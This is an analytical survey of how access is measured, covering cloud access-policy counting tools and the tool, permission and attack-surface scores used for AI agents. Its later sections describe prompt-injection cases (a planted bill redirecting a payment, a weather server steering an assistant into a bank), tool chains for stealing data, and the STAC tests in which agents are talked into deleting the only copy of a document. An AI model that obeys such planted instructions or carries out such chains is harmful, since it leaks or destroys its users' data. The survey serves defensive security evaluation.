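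These additions still leave a vast number of names that nobody uses. *Quacky* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022), a later paper about the tool, reports an average of about 2⁵⁷⁸⁸ requests for storage policies that users had posted on Amazon's forums, compared with about 2²³⁴⁵ for such policies in the first paper. A higher limit on name length would explain the difference. Neither average is very informative unless the reader knows the limit.

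If an organization has an inventory of its resources, the analyst can add it as a constraint so that only listed resources count. Suppose a company stores 500,000 objects, 2,000 of them in its "firewall" bucket. A policy that allows reading everything then permits 500,000 reads of existing objects. Restricting it to the bucket leaves 2,000, and restricting it to two objects leaves 2. The first restriction shrinks the count by a factor of 250, instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁶ without the inventory, and renaming the bucket no longer changes the count. The count is now the number of objects an intruder with this role could read today.

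But an inventory goes out of date. The wildcard policy will cover any object the company stores next week, and the count won't include it until someone runs the analysis again. The count also still weights every request equally, so if objects far outnumber buckets, removing the reading action from Amazon's support policy would still cut the count by roughly a fifth.

Counting is more reliable for comparing two versions of a policy than for judging one alone. Quacky counts the requests that the first version allows and the second doesn't, then the reverse. If both numbers are zero, the versions are equivalent. If only one is zero, one version is strictly more permissive, and the other number is how many extra requests it allows. To see how much these differences vary, Eiers and colleagues altered 29 policies in ways a careless employee might, such as by dropping a condition or replacing a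 list with a wildcard. Some altered policies allowed about 50 extra requests and others more than 2²⁰⁰⁰, but a yes-or-no tool would report all of them as "more permissive". *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same pair of counts as a way to measure the relative permissiveness of two policies.

If each policy allows some requests that the other doesn't, neither policy contains the other, and comparing their totals can be misleading. Eiers and colleagues compared Google's standard roles for creating stored objects and for viewing them. The viewer role allows twice as many requests as the creator role, and the two have no requests in common. Which role is more dangerous depends on whether the owner is more worried about leaks or about planted files.

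### Repairing a policy to meet a limit

A count can also serve as a target when repairing a policy. Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan (2023), in *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud*, wrote a program that takes a policy, a maximum number of requests and a list of requests that the repaired policy must still allow. The list is needed because a policy that denies every request meets any maximum.

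The program checks whether the policy is over the limit. If it is, the program finds the rule that allows the most requests and, within that rule, the combination of action and resource that contributes the most. It removes that combination and checks which required requests the policy now denies. It then works out a narrower pattern that covers those requests, adds the pattern to the rule and starts again. If it can't find patterns narrow enough, it replaces the patterns with the listed requests.

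To make the limits easier to read, the group expresses them as a number of unknown characters. Each unknown character has 256 possible values, so five of them allow 256⁵ (about 1.1 × 10¹²) names. In their example, the required requests read five log files with names such as "user00102", the limit is five unknown characters, and no resource name can be longer than 30 characters. A question mark stands for exactly one character.

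| Resource pattern | Unknown characters | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| backend/* | 22 | 9.6 × 10⁵² |
| backend/logs/user* | 13 | 2.0 × 10³¹ |
| backend/logs/user????? | 5 | 1.1 × 10¹² |

The last pattern is a sensible policy. If user numbers always have five digits, it matches at most 100,000 real files, and the other 99.99999 percent of the 1.1 trillion requests it allows are for files that will never exist. The repair blocks requests for every file outside the naming scheme, so judging it by the count understates the improvement.

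The group tested the program on 43 policies from user forums, with names of up to 100 characters. At a limit of 30 unknown characters, it repaired 29 policies (67 percent) using patterns and had to list individual requests for the other 14. It repaired 33 with patterns at a limit of 60, and all 43 at a limit of 80. With a setting that keeps more alternatives spelled out, it also repaired all 43 at the limit of 60, though the group acknowledges that this setting makes the patterns more like plain lists.

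These results show that the program can reach a numerical target without breaking the requests it was given, but they provide little evidence about whether the repaired policies would work in practice. The forum posts included no records of what their authors needed, so the group wrote 10 to 20 plausible requests for each policy. A repair that falls back on listing requests is especially likely to cause under-granting, since it will deny access to log files created after the repair. The program also starts with whatever contributes most to the count, so it may remove an action that checks for legal holds before one that reads customers' data.

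### When is a policy public?

Amazon offers its customers a safeguard called Block Public Access, which can stop them from attaching a policy that makes their data public. This requires a precise definition of "public". Generally, a policy should name a limited set of trusted parties, such as particular accounts. Network addresses complicate this because one company may own millions of them. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, explain that Amazon treats a policy as public if, after setting aside access for trusted parties, it allows requests from more than 2²⁴ (16,777,216) addresses. That is the size of the largest block that a single organization owns, and 1/256 of all addresses in IPv4, the older and still common numbering system.

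This count concerns only one field of the request, the address. An address counts once if the policy allows at least one request from it, no matter how many requests it allows or who makes them. Logicians call this *projective* model counting because it projects each solution onto a single variable.

The group's example is a policy for a bucket with two relevant allow rules. A user named Alice may connect from any address starting with 14 or 15, and a user named Bob from any address starting with 20 or 21. A deny rule blocks every address starting with 14. (Another rule allows access only to one specific account. Amazon assigns account numbers itself, so the account counts as trusted and the analysis drops the rule. Usernames don't count as trusted.)

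The method sorts addresses into classes that the policy treats alike, then tests one address from each class:

| Addresses starting with | Number of addresses | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16,777,216 | No |
| 15 | 16,777,216 | Yes |
| 20 or 21 | 33,554,432 | Yes |

The allowed classes add up to 50,331,648 addresses, so the policy is public. Finding this takes three tests instead of 67 million. A single formula combines the tests and the addition, and ordinary solvers can handle it. A second version avoids addition, for solvers that can't combine addition with text.

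They couldn't use Quacky's counter because it doesn't support the kind of formula Zelkova produces for addresses. They also considered Quacky too slow, citing an average of more than 100 seconds for simple policies on rented machines. That matches the 129 seconds Eiers and colleagues measured without their main speed-up. With the speed-up, the average was 10 seconds, which is still too slow for a check that Amazon wants to finish within three seconds.

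On 700,000 randomly chosen policies that mention addresses, the better of the two versions averaged 8 milliseconds and exceeded three seconds only seven times. Most of the policies were easy. Removing rules for trusted parties settled all but 225,215 of them, and the analysis found an average of only 1.1 classes per policy.

This is the most convincing use of counting here because it counts addresses. They come from a fixed, finite set, so the result doesn't depend on a length limit or on how anyone names a bucket. The count also measures how widely the policy opens the data, which is what the safeguard is meant to check. The threshold is still a judgment, which Amazon made after talking to customers. A policy that allows exactly 16,777,216 addresses passes, even if they belong to a company that rents servers to anyone.

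### Cutting permissions down to what the logs show

Another approach starts from what a program has done. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes IAM-PolicyRefiner, a tool that takes a policy and a log of the requests it has granted. The tool looks for the least permissive policy that still allows every logged request and keeps the original's structure, so that the policy's owner can read the changes. One policy is less permissive than another if it allows only some of the requests the other allows, so the comparison doesn't involve a count.

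In the group's example, an instructor gives teaching assistants a loose policy for a practice run of a course. One rule lets them use any action whose name starts with "Get" on anything in the course's bucket. The log contains only requests to read objects in the fall-term folder, so the tool narrows the rule to that action and that folder. Another rule allows every operation on the course's encryption keys from any network address. The tool narrows it to encrypting and decrypting with one key, from a range of 65,536 addresses. The tool doesn't limit the policy to the exact files in the log, because students will submit new ones.

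The group tested the tool on 11 real roles in Amazon accounts that colleagues volunteered, using three months of logs with roughly 65,000 to 322,000 requests per role. It removed about 76 percent of a role's allowed actions on average and narrowed or removed about 88 percent of the resource entries. The cuts ranged from 3 of 7 actions to 233 of 235. Across all roles, the total number of allowed actions fell from 1,278 to 67, or about 95 percent. The per-role average is lower because it counts a role with 7 actions as much as one with 726.

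Unlike the repair study, this one measured under-granting on real requests. The group refined each policy using only the first part of its log, then checked how many requests in the full log the refined policy would allow. For six of the 11 roles, policies refined on the first 5 percent of the log allowed every request. For one role, a policy refined on the first 10 percent allowed only 62 percent of requests. Programs in such roles created resources early in the period and deleted them or moved data later, so the early log didn't include every kind of request they would make. With the first half of the log, all 11 policies allowed every request.

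That is good evidence for routine work within a three-month period, but rarer tasks, such as a yearly job, may stop working, as with the trimmed Linux kernels. The tool also keeps whatever is in the log, which the group assumes contains no malicious requests. If an attacker has already been using a permission, the refined policy will preserve it.

The group also tried adding a rule to deny the actions that a role had not used in 180 days. In the first attempt, the rule denied every request for all six roles tested, because the tool searched for a single pattern that covered all the unused actions. Their names came from different services and shared no prefix, so the only such pattern was a wildcard. These useless policies would have scored perfectly on any measure of permissiveness. When the group let the tool list several patterns instead, it removed about 57 percent of the actions on average.

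## How are the tools and permissions of an AI agent counted?

Most measures of an AI agent's access count its tools or permissions, and some give the dangerous ones more weight. Counting is a good way to find access that an agent doesn't need. But nobody has shown that risk falls in proportion to these counts, and a count also falls when a restriction removes access the agent needs. A lower count therefore means little without knowing the share of legitimate tasks that the restriction breaks.

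### What a list of tools leaves out

A cloud access policy allows or denies requests that have a fixed set of fields, so it is clear what to count. But an agent's access has several layers, and restricting one can leave the others unchanged. The table shows five levels at which an operator could restrict the office agent, which has 20 mail and file tools and must send the March totals to an accountant.

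| Level | What to count | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Tools the model can choose from | 20 | 5 |
| Calls | Messages it may send during the task | No limit | 1 |
| Arguments | Addresses it may write to | Any | 1 |
| Returned data | Spreadsheet cells it receives | All | The totals |
| Delegation | Folders a helper agent can read | All | 1 |

Limiting the data that tools return doesn't change the number of tools or permissions, but an agent that receives only a spreadsheet's totals can't leak the salaries on the next sheet. Returning less data also reduces the agent's exposure to prompt injection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that an inbox the agent needs authority to read may also contain an attacker's instructions.

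The rent example from AgentDojo showed that a list of tool names is too coarse. Listing the permitted arguments doesn't always solve the problem, because the right value may be unknown when the task starts. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, while an attacker has planted instructions elsewhere to make the same payment to a different account. Nobody can write the recipient into a permission before the agent reads the bill.

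ToolFence deals with this by specifying where a value must come from. Each permission names a tool, the effect it may have, the source of each sensitive argument and a budget for its use. Before a payment goes out, a monitor checks that the recipient is the one in the bill. A second identical payment exceeds the budget, so the monitor blocks it.

Suppose an agent pays bills through a bank that accepts transfers to 10,000 accounts. If the amount is fixed, the agent can make 10,000 different payments when it can choose any recipient, but only one when a rule requires the recipient to match the bill. A tool list contains one payment tool in both cases. The rule doesn't guarantee that the payment is safe, because an attacker who can edit the bill can choose the recipient.

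Counting connected services is even coarser. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns that approving a familiar service is not the same as approving every action it offers. For example, searching support tickets and administering the ticket system carry quite different risks. An update may also add a write action to a read-only connector, which makes an earlier count too low even though the operator has changed nothing.

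### Counting published tools

Stein counted the tools that developers publish for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which a program called a server offers tools to agents. Stein found 73,338 candidate servers on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Removing duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that weren't servers with clearly described tools left 19,388 servers. They offered 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

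A language model sorted the tools by direct impact into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyze it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. It also sorted them by generality, as either narrow or general-purpose.

Fourteen experts each labeled 100 tools, and their labels for direct impact matched the model's 81 percent of the time. Six experts' labels for generality matched the model's 72 percent of the time, so the generality figures are less certain. The model also assigned generality labels to whole servers, so every tool on a server has the same label.

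| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (any of the above) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Half of the published tools only read data, but tools that act rose from 27 to 65 percent of monthly downloads over the 16 months. General-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 percent. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Most action tools support occupations in which, according to a survey of American workers, decisions have medium consequences. Finance is the exception, with more tools for high-stakes work than expected from the overall pattern.

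The number of published tools is a poor measure of how much they are used. Servers from registered companies such as PayPal and Google offer fewer than 5 percent of the tools but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Downloads are a better measure, though Stein could match them to only 3,854 servers. Download counts also record installations rather than calls, so they include tools that no agent ever uses and may miss tools that run remotely or from a saved copy.

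Stein also treats each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. A server with 30 tools and 1,000 installations adds 30,000 uses, while a server with two tools and as many installations adds 2,000. The shares therefore depend partly on how many tools developers put on a server. The rise of action tools is large enough to be a convincing trend in what developers install, but the percentages are rough.

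The number of public tools grew 36-fold in 13 months, from about 4,888 to 177,000, and Stein concludes that the action space of agents is growing rapidly. This count measures the supply of tools, but an individual agent's action space depends on the tools its operator has connected. An agent with the same five tools at the start and end of that period gained no new actions from the growth. Tool counts can also fall as capability grows, for instance when an operator replaces 12 narrow tools with one that controls a browser. Stein acknowledges that if general-purpose tools keep spreading, tool counts will become less and less informative about what agents are doing.

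### Weighting permissions by severity

For a single agent, a list of permissions is a better starting point. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan uses 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending a web request. The four most dangerous have a weight of 3, eight have a weight of 2 and three have a weight of 1, so an agent with every permission scores

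4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

Noyan tested ways to lower this score on a fictional company with six departments. A language model wrote 600 office tasks for it and labeled each with the permissions it needs. The first way is a role limit, which gives an agent only its department's permissions. The second is a classifier, a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks to predict the permissions a task needs from its description. The table shows averages for the other 100 tasks.

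| Control | Permissions removed (of 15) | Points removed (of 31) | Share of weighted surface removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role limits | 3.55 | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 12.59 | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 12.61 | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

The weights make almost no difference to the main result. The two controls together remove 84.4 percent of the weighted surface and 84.1 percent of the unweighted permissions (12.61 of 15). The weights matter more for role limits, which remove 27.9 percent of the weighted surface but 23.7 percent of the permissions.

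The last column is the more worrying one. Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use: fewer than 10 percent of tasks should lack a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, should average at least 90 percent. The classifier's precision was 91.5 percent, but 21 percent of tasks lacked a needed permission, more than twice the limit. No setting met both conditions. With the strictest, 27 percent of tasks lacked a needed permission. The loosest lowered this to 16 percent but nearly doubled the unneeded access per task, from 0.53 to 0.97 points.

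A score can improve because of mistakes. Adding role limits to the classifier raised the score from 84.2 to 84.4 percent, but the whole increase came from removing two more permissions across the 100 tasks, both of which the tasks needed.

The classifier leaves an average of 4.89 points per task, of which only 0.53 are unneeded. The tasks therefore need at least 4.36 points on average, so any system that removes more than about 86 percent of the surface will break some of them. A system that removed 95 percent would score higher than this one but work less well, and one with a perfect score would work even worse.

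The baseline also inflates the result, because the 84.4 percent reduction is relative to an agent that has all 15 permissions for every task. Compared with an agent that already has role limits, adding the classifier removes 78.3 percent. Listing more permissions that no task needs would raise the 84.4 percent figure without any change to the controls. With 15 more, each with a weight of 2, the maximum would be 61 and the same system would remove 92 percent.

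Noyan also wrote three prohibition rules, each of which removes one permission from a dangerous pair. One withdraws web requests from an agent that can also read databases, because the two together would let it send the data out. Some departments are exempt from rules that conflict with their work. The rules never applied once the classifier had run. To see whether they could serve as a backup, Noyan tested them without the classifier, on agents with all of their department's permissions.

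| Department | Points before | Points after | Reduction | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6%) |
| Security | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Data and Analytics | 22 | 19 | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31%) |

The other three departments had no forbidden pair, so the rules changed nothing there. In each department in the table, agents lost the same permission, web requests, worth 3 points. The loss blocked 6 percent of tasks in one department and 31 percent in another, a difference the points don't measure. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent didn't need both halves of the forbidden pair, but the rules still applied because the department held both. Noyan recommends checking which permissions an agent uses as it works, but did not test this.

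An agent that lacks a permission can ask a person for it, so under-granting doesn't always make a task fail. But each request takes someone's time, and a restriction that people keep overriding doesn't restrict much. Evaluators should measure the reduction and the under-granting rate on the same tasks, so they can see whether improving one makes the other worse.

### Does 85 percent less surface mean 85 percent less risk?

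Noyan writes that a control that removes 85 percent of the weighted surface has "effectively closed 85% of the cyber security risk". The experiment can't support this, because all 600 tasks are legitimate and nobody attacked the system. The claim also requires assumptions that are unlikely to hold.

Let *p* be the chance that someone misuses a permission and *L* the resulting loss. If permissions were independent, the expected loss would be the sum of every permission's *p* × *L*. Removing 85 percent of the weighted surface is guaranteed to remove 85 percent of that sum only if each permission's *p* × *L* is proportional to its weight. Reading the database would then have to contribute exactly three times as much expected loss as any permission with a weight of 1.

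Suppose instead that misuse is equally likely for every permission but costs 100 in the top tier, 10 in the middle and 1 in the bottom. The total is then 4 × 100 + 8 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 483. Consider two agents that each keep 5 of the 31 points:

| Permissions kept | Weighted surface removed | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| One top-tier, one middle-tier | 84% | 77% |
| Two middle-tier, one bottom-tier | 84% | 96% |

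The first agent still has more than five times the expected loss of the second. The invented losses are no more authoritative than the original weights, but they show how much the comparison depends on the values chosen. The weights for *Ajar*, which run from 1 to 27, would produce a different result.

Permissions aren't independent either. An agent left with only database reading and web requests has lost 25 of its 31 points, or 81 percent, but can still send the whole database to a stranger. If web requests are the only way to send data out, removing only them from the full set of permissions prevents the theft but lowers the score by just 10 percent. The prohibition rules exist because some pairs of permissions are more dangerous together than separately. A sum of weights ignores this, as it did for Windows.

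The score is more reliable for comparing two versions of the same agent when one version has only some of the other's permissions. The smaller set allows no direct action that the larger one doesn't, however the permissions are weighted. The version with fewer permissions could still be less safe if it lacks a protective one, such as the ability to lock a compromised account.

### Which inputs can anyone observe?

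Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, try to measure some of what fixed weights leave out. OpenClaw is an agent system that people run on their own machines, where it can execute commands. The proposed score adds up a product for each interface an attacker might use, such as a network port or the function that installs new skills:

attack surface = Σ *P* × *I* × *γ* × *λ*

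*P* is the share of trial attacks that succeed. *I* is the share of the system's resources and credentials that a successful attacker can reach. *γ* (gamma) is the agent's privilege after the attack divided by its privilege before. *λ* (lambda) represents how long the weakness stays unfixed. All four are scaled between 0 and 1.

Multiplication has an advantage over adding fixed weights because it gives a low score to an interface that is easy to attack but exposes few resources. Suppose *γ* and *λ* are both 1. An interface where 90 percent of attacks succeed but reach only 1 percent of resources scores 0.009. One where 30 percent succeed and reach 60 percent of resources scores 0.18, or 20 times as much.

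The values are hard to determine. *P* depends on the attacks tried and on the model. In one comparison, prompt injection succeeded in 37 percent of trials with GPT-5.2 and 31 percent with DeepSeek-R1, so replacing the model changes the score even if every permission stays the same. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may not represent attackers who adapt.

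*γ* relies on another formula, in which privilege is

α × (number of credentials) + β × log(number of possible actions + 1)

The constants α and β set the weights of credentials and actions. With both at 1 and a natural logarithm, an agent with two credentials and 20 actions scores 5.04. Cutting the actions to five lowers the score by about a quarter, to 3.79, while removing one credential instead lowers it by about a fifth. If α were 2, removing the credential would have the larger effect. The formula counts all actions equally, so a payment adds as much as a calendar entry.

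Scaling *γ* can also give too little weight to harmful actions that gain no privilege. An agent that leaks a file it was already allowed to read gains no privilege, so its ratio is 1. If the analyst divides by the largest ratio in the system, say 5, the leak counts a fifth as much as an attack that gains new privileges and has that ratio, even if the leak does as much damage.

Jamshidi and colleagues also report the *entropy* of the attack surface, which measures how evenly the total is spread across interfaces. It was 0.42 in normal use, 0.71 under prompt injection and 0.55 with defenses in place. These values don't measure the attack surface's size, because entropy can fall while the total grows. For example, two interfaces that each score 0.1 have an entropy of 0.69, but if one of them rises to 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33 and the total becomes five times larger.

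OpenAI defines three terms but gives no formula. An agent's *reachable surface* is all the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the places it can send things. Its *effective blast radius* is the damage it could still do with security controls in force. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result it can cause before someone or something else has to make a decision.

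OpenAI's example is an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. Requiring a person to approve each message reduces the blast radius, since the agent can't send one by itself. But the agent can still read the records, and it might reveal them through another permitted route. A permission count that ignored approvals would leave out this reduction, while one that treated approval as closing every route would overstate it.

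These measures all mix things that an operator can look up with things that somebody has to estimate:

| Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Configuration files and credentials |
| Severity weights | Judgment |
| Chance of a successful attack (*P*) | Trials, valid for the attacks and model tested |
| Share of resources reached (*I*) | An inventory, if all resources count equally |
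| Gain in privilege (*γ*) | Records from before and after an attack, plus chosen constants |
| Persistence (*λ*) | Repair times for earlier weaknesses |
| Effective blast radius | Tests of the controls, plus a judgment about harm |

The reachable surface is the easiest input to observe but the weakest indicator of likely harm. Adding the other inputs makes a score reflect risk more closely but also makes it less certain. Combining the inputs into one number hides which ones the analyst measured and which the analyst chose, so it is better to report them separately.

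### Granted and used permissions

Another way to find excess access is to compare the permissions an agent has with those it uses. This needs no severity weights, and both counts come from records. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which found that users and programs exercised only 1 percent of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8 percent of which had more permissions than they needed.

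The two figures are not comparable because the first measures how much of the access went unused, while the second counts the workflows that had any unnecessary permissions. The second figure would be the same if each of those workflows had only one.

The ratio also depends on what counts as a permission. In an example from the same paper, a user asks a coding agent to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository, which stores a project's code. The agent's access token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can access. The task needs two tools that only read. If we count tools, the agent needs 5 percent of its access. If we instead count combinations of tool and repository, and the user has 50 repositories that every tool works on, the agent needs two of 2,000 combinations, or 0.1 percent. Restricting the token to one repository would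 remove 98 percent of the combinations but none of the tools.

Neither the permissions an agent has nor the permissions it uses show exactly what it needs. An agent may need an unused permission for a task it does once a year. Policies based on Amazon's logs had the same problem. An agent may also use a permission it could have done without. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 percent of cases. A policy based on such an agent's logs would still grant the unnecessary permissions.

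These ratios also don't reflect how long an agent holds a permission. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* proposes counting each minute of access above a small baseline as 1 unit for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The units are multiplied by 1.5 when the agent has had one of three things during the session (untrusted input, sensitive data or a way to affect the outside world) and by 3 when it has had two. The system refuses any request that would give the agent all three.

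In the paper's example, an agent that has been reading public comments must repair a public project. Holding read and write access then counts as (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, so an agent that holds both for 20 minutes accumulates 240 units. An agent that reads first, requests write access when it needs it and gives up both permissions when it finishes accumulates 93 units and can write for only six minutes. A count of permissions would be the same for both agents.

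The prices are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested whether agents would respond to them. The cost is a way to rank options and limit exposure, which is more defensible than treating chosen weights as percentages of risk. According to the paper, the cost is neither a probability of compromise nor an estimate of loss.

The proposal also shows that any count based on granted permissions can miss some of an agent's access. The system that issues permissions can count only what it has issued, but a tool may have its own credential or keep a token that the operator thought had expired. An agent that can call the tool may be able to use that access too.

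## How much can an agent reach beyond the permissions it is given?

An agent can reach far beyond the permissions it is given, and the number of permissions doesn't determine how far. A single permission may let it grant itself all the others, or leave a message where a more powerful agent will read it. Analysts can calculate a worst case by tracing what each permitted step makes possible. When researchers did this for real cloud accounts, most of the dangerous access they found was direct, and the rest appeared only when they traced several steps.

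### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) draws this distinction for ordinary programs. A program's permissions determine what it may do to the things it can access directly, such as a file. Its *authority* also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In the paper's example, a program called Alice may read the system's password file and a program called Bob may not. If Alice is allowed to send messages to Bob and sends him copies of the file, Bob has the authority to read it without the permission, and neither program has broken a rule. An agent's reach is its authority in this sense plus whatever it achieves by influencing people.

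An administrator can look up Bob's permissions, but Bob's authority also depends on what Alice does. Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to bound that authority. The first uses only the arrangement of permissions. If Alice can read the file and write to Bob, its contents might reach him, but without any such path they cannot. The second also uses knowledge of how some of the programs behave. If Alice is a short program that reports only the number of lines in the file, Bob can learn only that number about the file.

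With AI agents, an analyst can use the known behavior of a monitor or a simple tool to narrow the limit on what the agent can reach, but has to assume that the language model might pass on anything. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) shows why with an assistant connected to a weather server and a banking server. The weather server can't query the banking server, but it can instruct the assistant to do so. Unless something else intervenes, installing any server gives it authority over the data of all the others.

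Miller and Shapiro point out that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority. The two differ for the mail agent, which has no permission to pay an invoice but has authority over payments if a bill-paying agent acts on its messages.

### One tool that can do anything

How much access a tool needs depends partly on who chooses what it works on. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can copy a file. With `cp`, the user types two file names and the program opens the files itself. The user could have typed any name, so `cp` must be able to open every file that the user can. With `cat`, in the form they discuss, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`. `cat` therefore needs access only to those two files, although on ordinary systems it runs with all of the user's access.

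An agent's tools differ in the same way. A tool that accepts any file name needs access to every file the agent might name, while a tool that receives one open file doesn't. A command shell is the extreme case because it accepts any command. An agent whose only tool is a shell can read, change and delete files, send them over the network and install more software, as far as its user account allows. If an agent has a shell and 19 narrow tools, removing the narrow tools lowers the tool count by 95 percent but may not change the agent's reach at all, while removing only the shell may eliminate most of it.

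Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, searched 12,230 tools published on 1,360 MCP servers for three abilities that someone stealing data through an agent would need: taking in outside text, where an attacker can plant instructions; reading private data; and sending data out. A language model classified the tools from their descriptions and three reviewers checked its answers, which left 5,666 candidates. The researchers then ran the candidates in a real agent application and confirmed at least one of the abilities in 1,062 tools, or 8.7 percent of the original 12,230.

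| Confirmed ability | Tools |
|---|---|
| Takes in outside text | 487 |
| Reads private data | 406 |
| Sends data out | 190 |
| All three | 2 |

One of the two tools with all three abilities executes commands, and it can carry out the whole theft by itself.

Scoring tools by their descriptions flagged 5,666 as risky, more than five times the 1,062 that tests confirmed. The true number could be higher than 1,062, since a tool that failed in this test might work on a computer with different accounts or files.

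### Harmless tools in combination

Almost every other theft of this kind needs several tools. Choosing one confirmed tool for each step gives 487 × 406 × 190 combinations, or about 37.6 million, a few of which use the same tool twice. No agent has all these tools, so this isn't a count of real weaknesses, but it shows why approving tools one at a time is not enough. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, warns that each tool in such a chain may comply with every security policy. One of its examples, a database query tool combined with an email tool, resembles the pair of permissions that Noyan's rules kept apart.

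Reviewing every combination of tools quickly becomes impractical as an agent gains tools. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Zhao and colleagues labeled each tool by its abilities, which lets a reviewer check whether the agent has all three abilities without examining each group. The labels must be right, and they cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought of beforehand.

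*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would carry out sequences of actions whose harm becomes apparent only at the end. In one case, the user asks the agent to compress an important document into an archive, then delete the original as a duplicate, then delete all archives to free up disk space. Each request seems routine, but the last one deletes the only remaining copy of the document.

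The group used a language model to plan 483 such sequences of two to six tool calls, then ran them in simulated environments to make sure they worked. Each test began with a prepared conversation in which the agent had apparently made every call except the last. Another model, playing the user, then had up to three turns to get the agent to make the last call. It succeeded in an average of 91.2 percent of cases across agents based on eight models.

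This figure overstates what the harmless-looking steps contribute. Only the calls before the last one had to be harmless on their own. In a comparison on 390 cases, the final request succeeded 72.8 percent of the time without the earlier steps and 95.1 percent with them, so the earlier steps added about 22 percentage points. The simulated user also knew all the tools and data in advance. On 32 tasks with real tool servers, where it had to find out what was available, the success rate was 35.5 percent with prepared sequences and 12.5 percent without. GPT-4.1 planned the sequences and judged the results, and the agents used 2024 and 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced.

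The success rates measure the models' judgment more than what they are able to do. An agent that can delete files could have destroyed the document in one call, so the longer sequence disguises the purpose but doesn't let the agent do anything more. Removing either the database tool or the email tool would prevent the leak that needs both. Removing the compression tool would not protect the document, because the agent could still delete it.

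### Requests that change permissions

So far we have assumed that the agent's permissions stay fixed. In a cloud account, some requests change permissions, so an agent can use a harmless-looking permission to gain a dangerous one.

Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, built a tool to look for such sequences in Amazon's cloud, AWS. They represent an organization's access rules as a *finite transition system*, a limited set of states with rules for moving from one to another. A state records the organization's resources and policies, and the accounts and roles whose credentials an attacker holds. (A *role* is an identity that a user or program can take on temporarily.) An attacker can make a request only if the policies in the current state allow it. If the request is one that can help an attack along, it changes the state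 in a specified way:

| Request | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Create a role | One of a fixed number of spare roles becomes active |
| Edit a role's policy | The policy now allows whatever the attacker wants |
| Delete a policy | Its allow rules and deny rules stop applying |
| Take on a role | The attacker gains the role's credentials |
| Run a function after replacing its code | The attacker gains the credentials of the function's role |

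These simplifications keep the number of states finite. An attacker could write an unlimited number of policies, but the model records only whether each policy is original, updated or deleted. In the model, the attacker already knows what resources exist, so requests that only read information about the organization have no effect on later steps.

An attack can involve giving up permissions to gain others, and deleting a policy can increase access by removing its deny rules. In Shevrin and Margalit's example, an administrator in department 2 may create and change any role whose name starts with "dept2/", except the administrator's own. A bucket of classified files has a policy that lets only department 1 read them, so at the start the administrator may read none of them. Someone who steals the administrator's credentials can still read the files in five steps: create a new department 2 role,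 give it full rights over storage, take on that role, delete the bucket's policy and read the files.

To find such attacks, the tool builds a logical formula that is true only if a one-step attack can reach a chosen target, and gives it to a solver. If the solver finds no solution, the tool tries two steps, then three, and so on. This method, *bounded model checking*, covers all sequences of a given length without checking them one by one.

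The security team of a large financial institution tried the tool on an AWS organization with about 100 accounts, before its policies went into use. The team ran 141 queries, such as whether anyone could gain read access to certain stored objects, and limited paths to ten steps. The tool found at least one path for 99 of the queries. About 60 percent of the paths had only one step, and some of those gave people access they were supposed to have. Only two paths had five steps. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing. Changing one policy was usually enough to close most of the paths to a target, so a small cut in permissions can reduce reach by much more.

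They measured speed separately by planting attacks in copies of real configurations and searching for them on a laptop. In single accounts with 200 to 700 resources, the tool found attacks of up to five steps in under 40 seconds. Searching for a two-step attack across accounts took 26 seconds with five accounts, 63 with ten and 389 with 80. The times for ten and 80 accounts are longer than the "under a minute" that the paper's abstract gives for tens of accounts.

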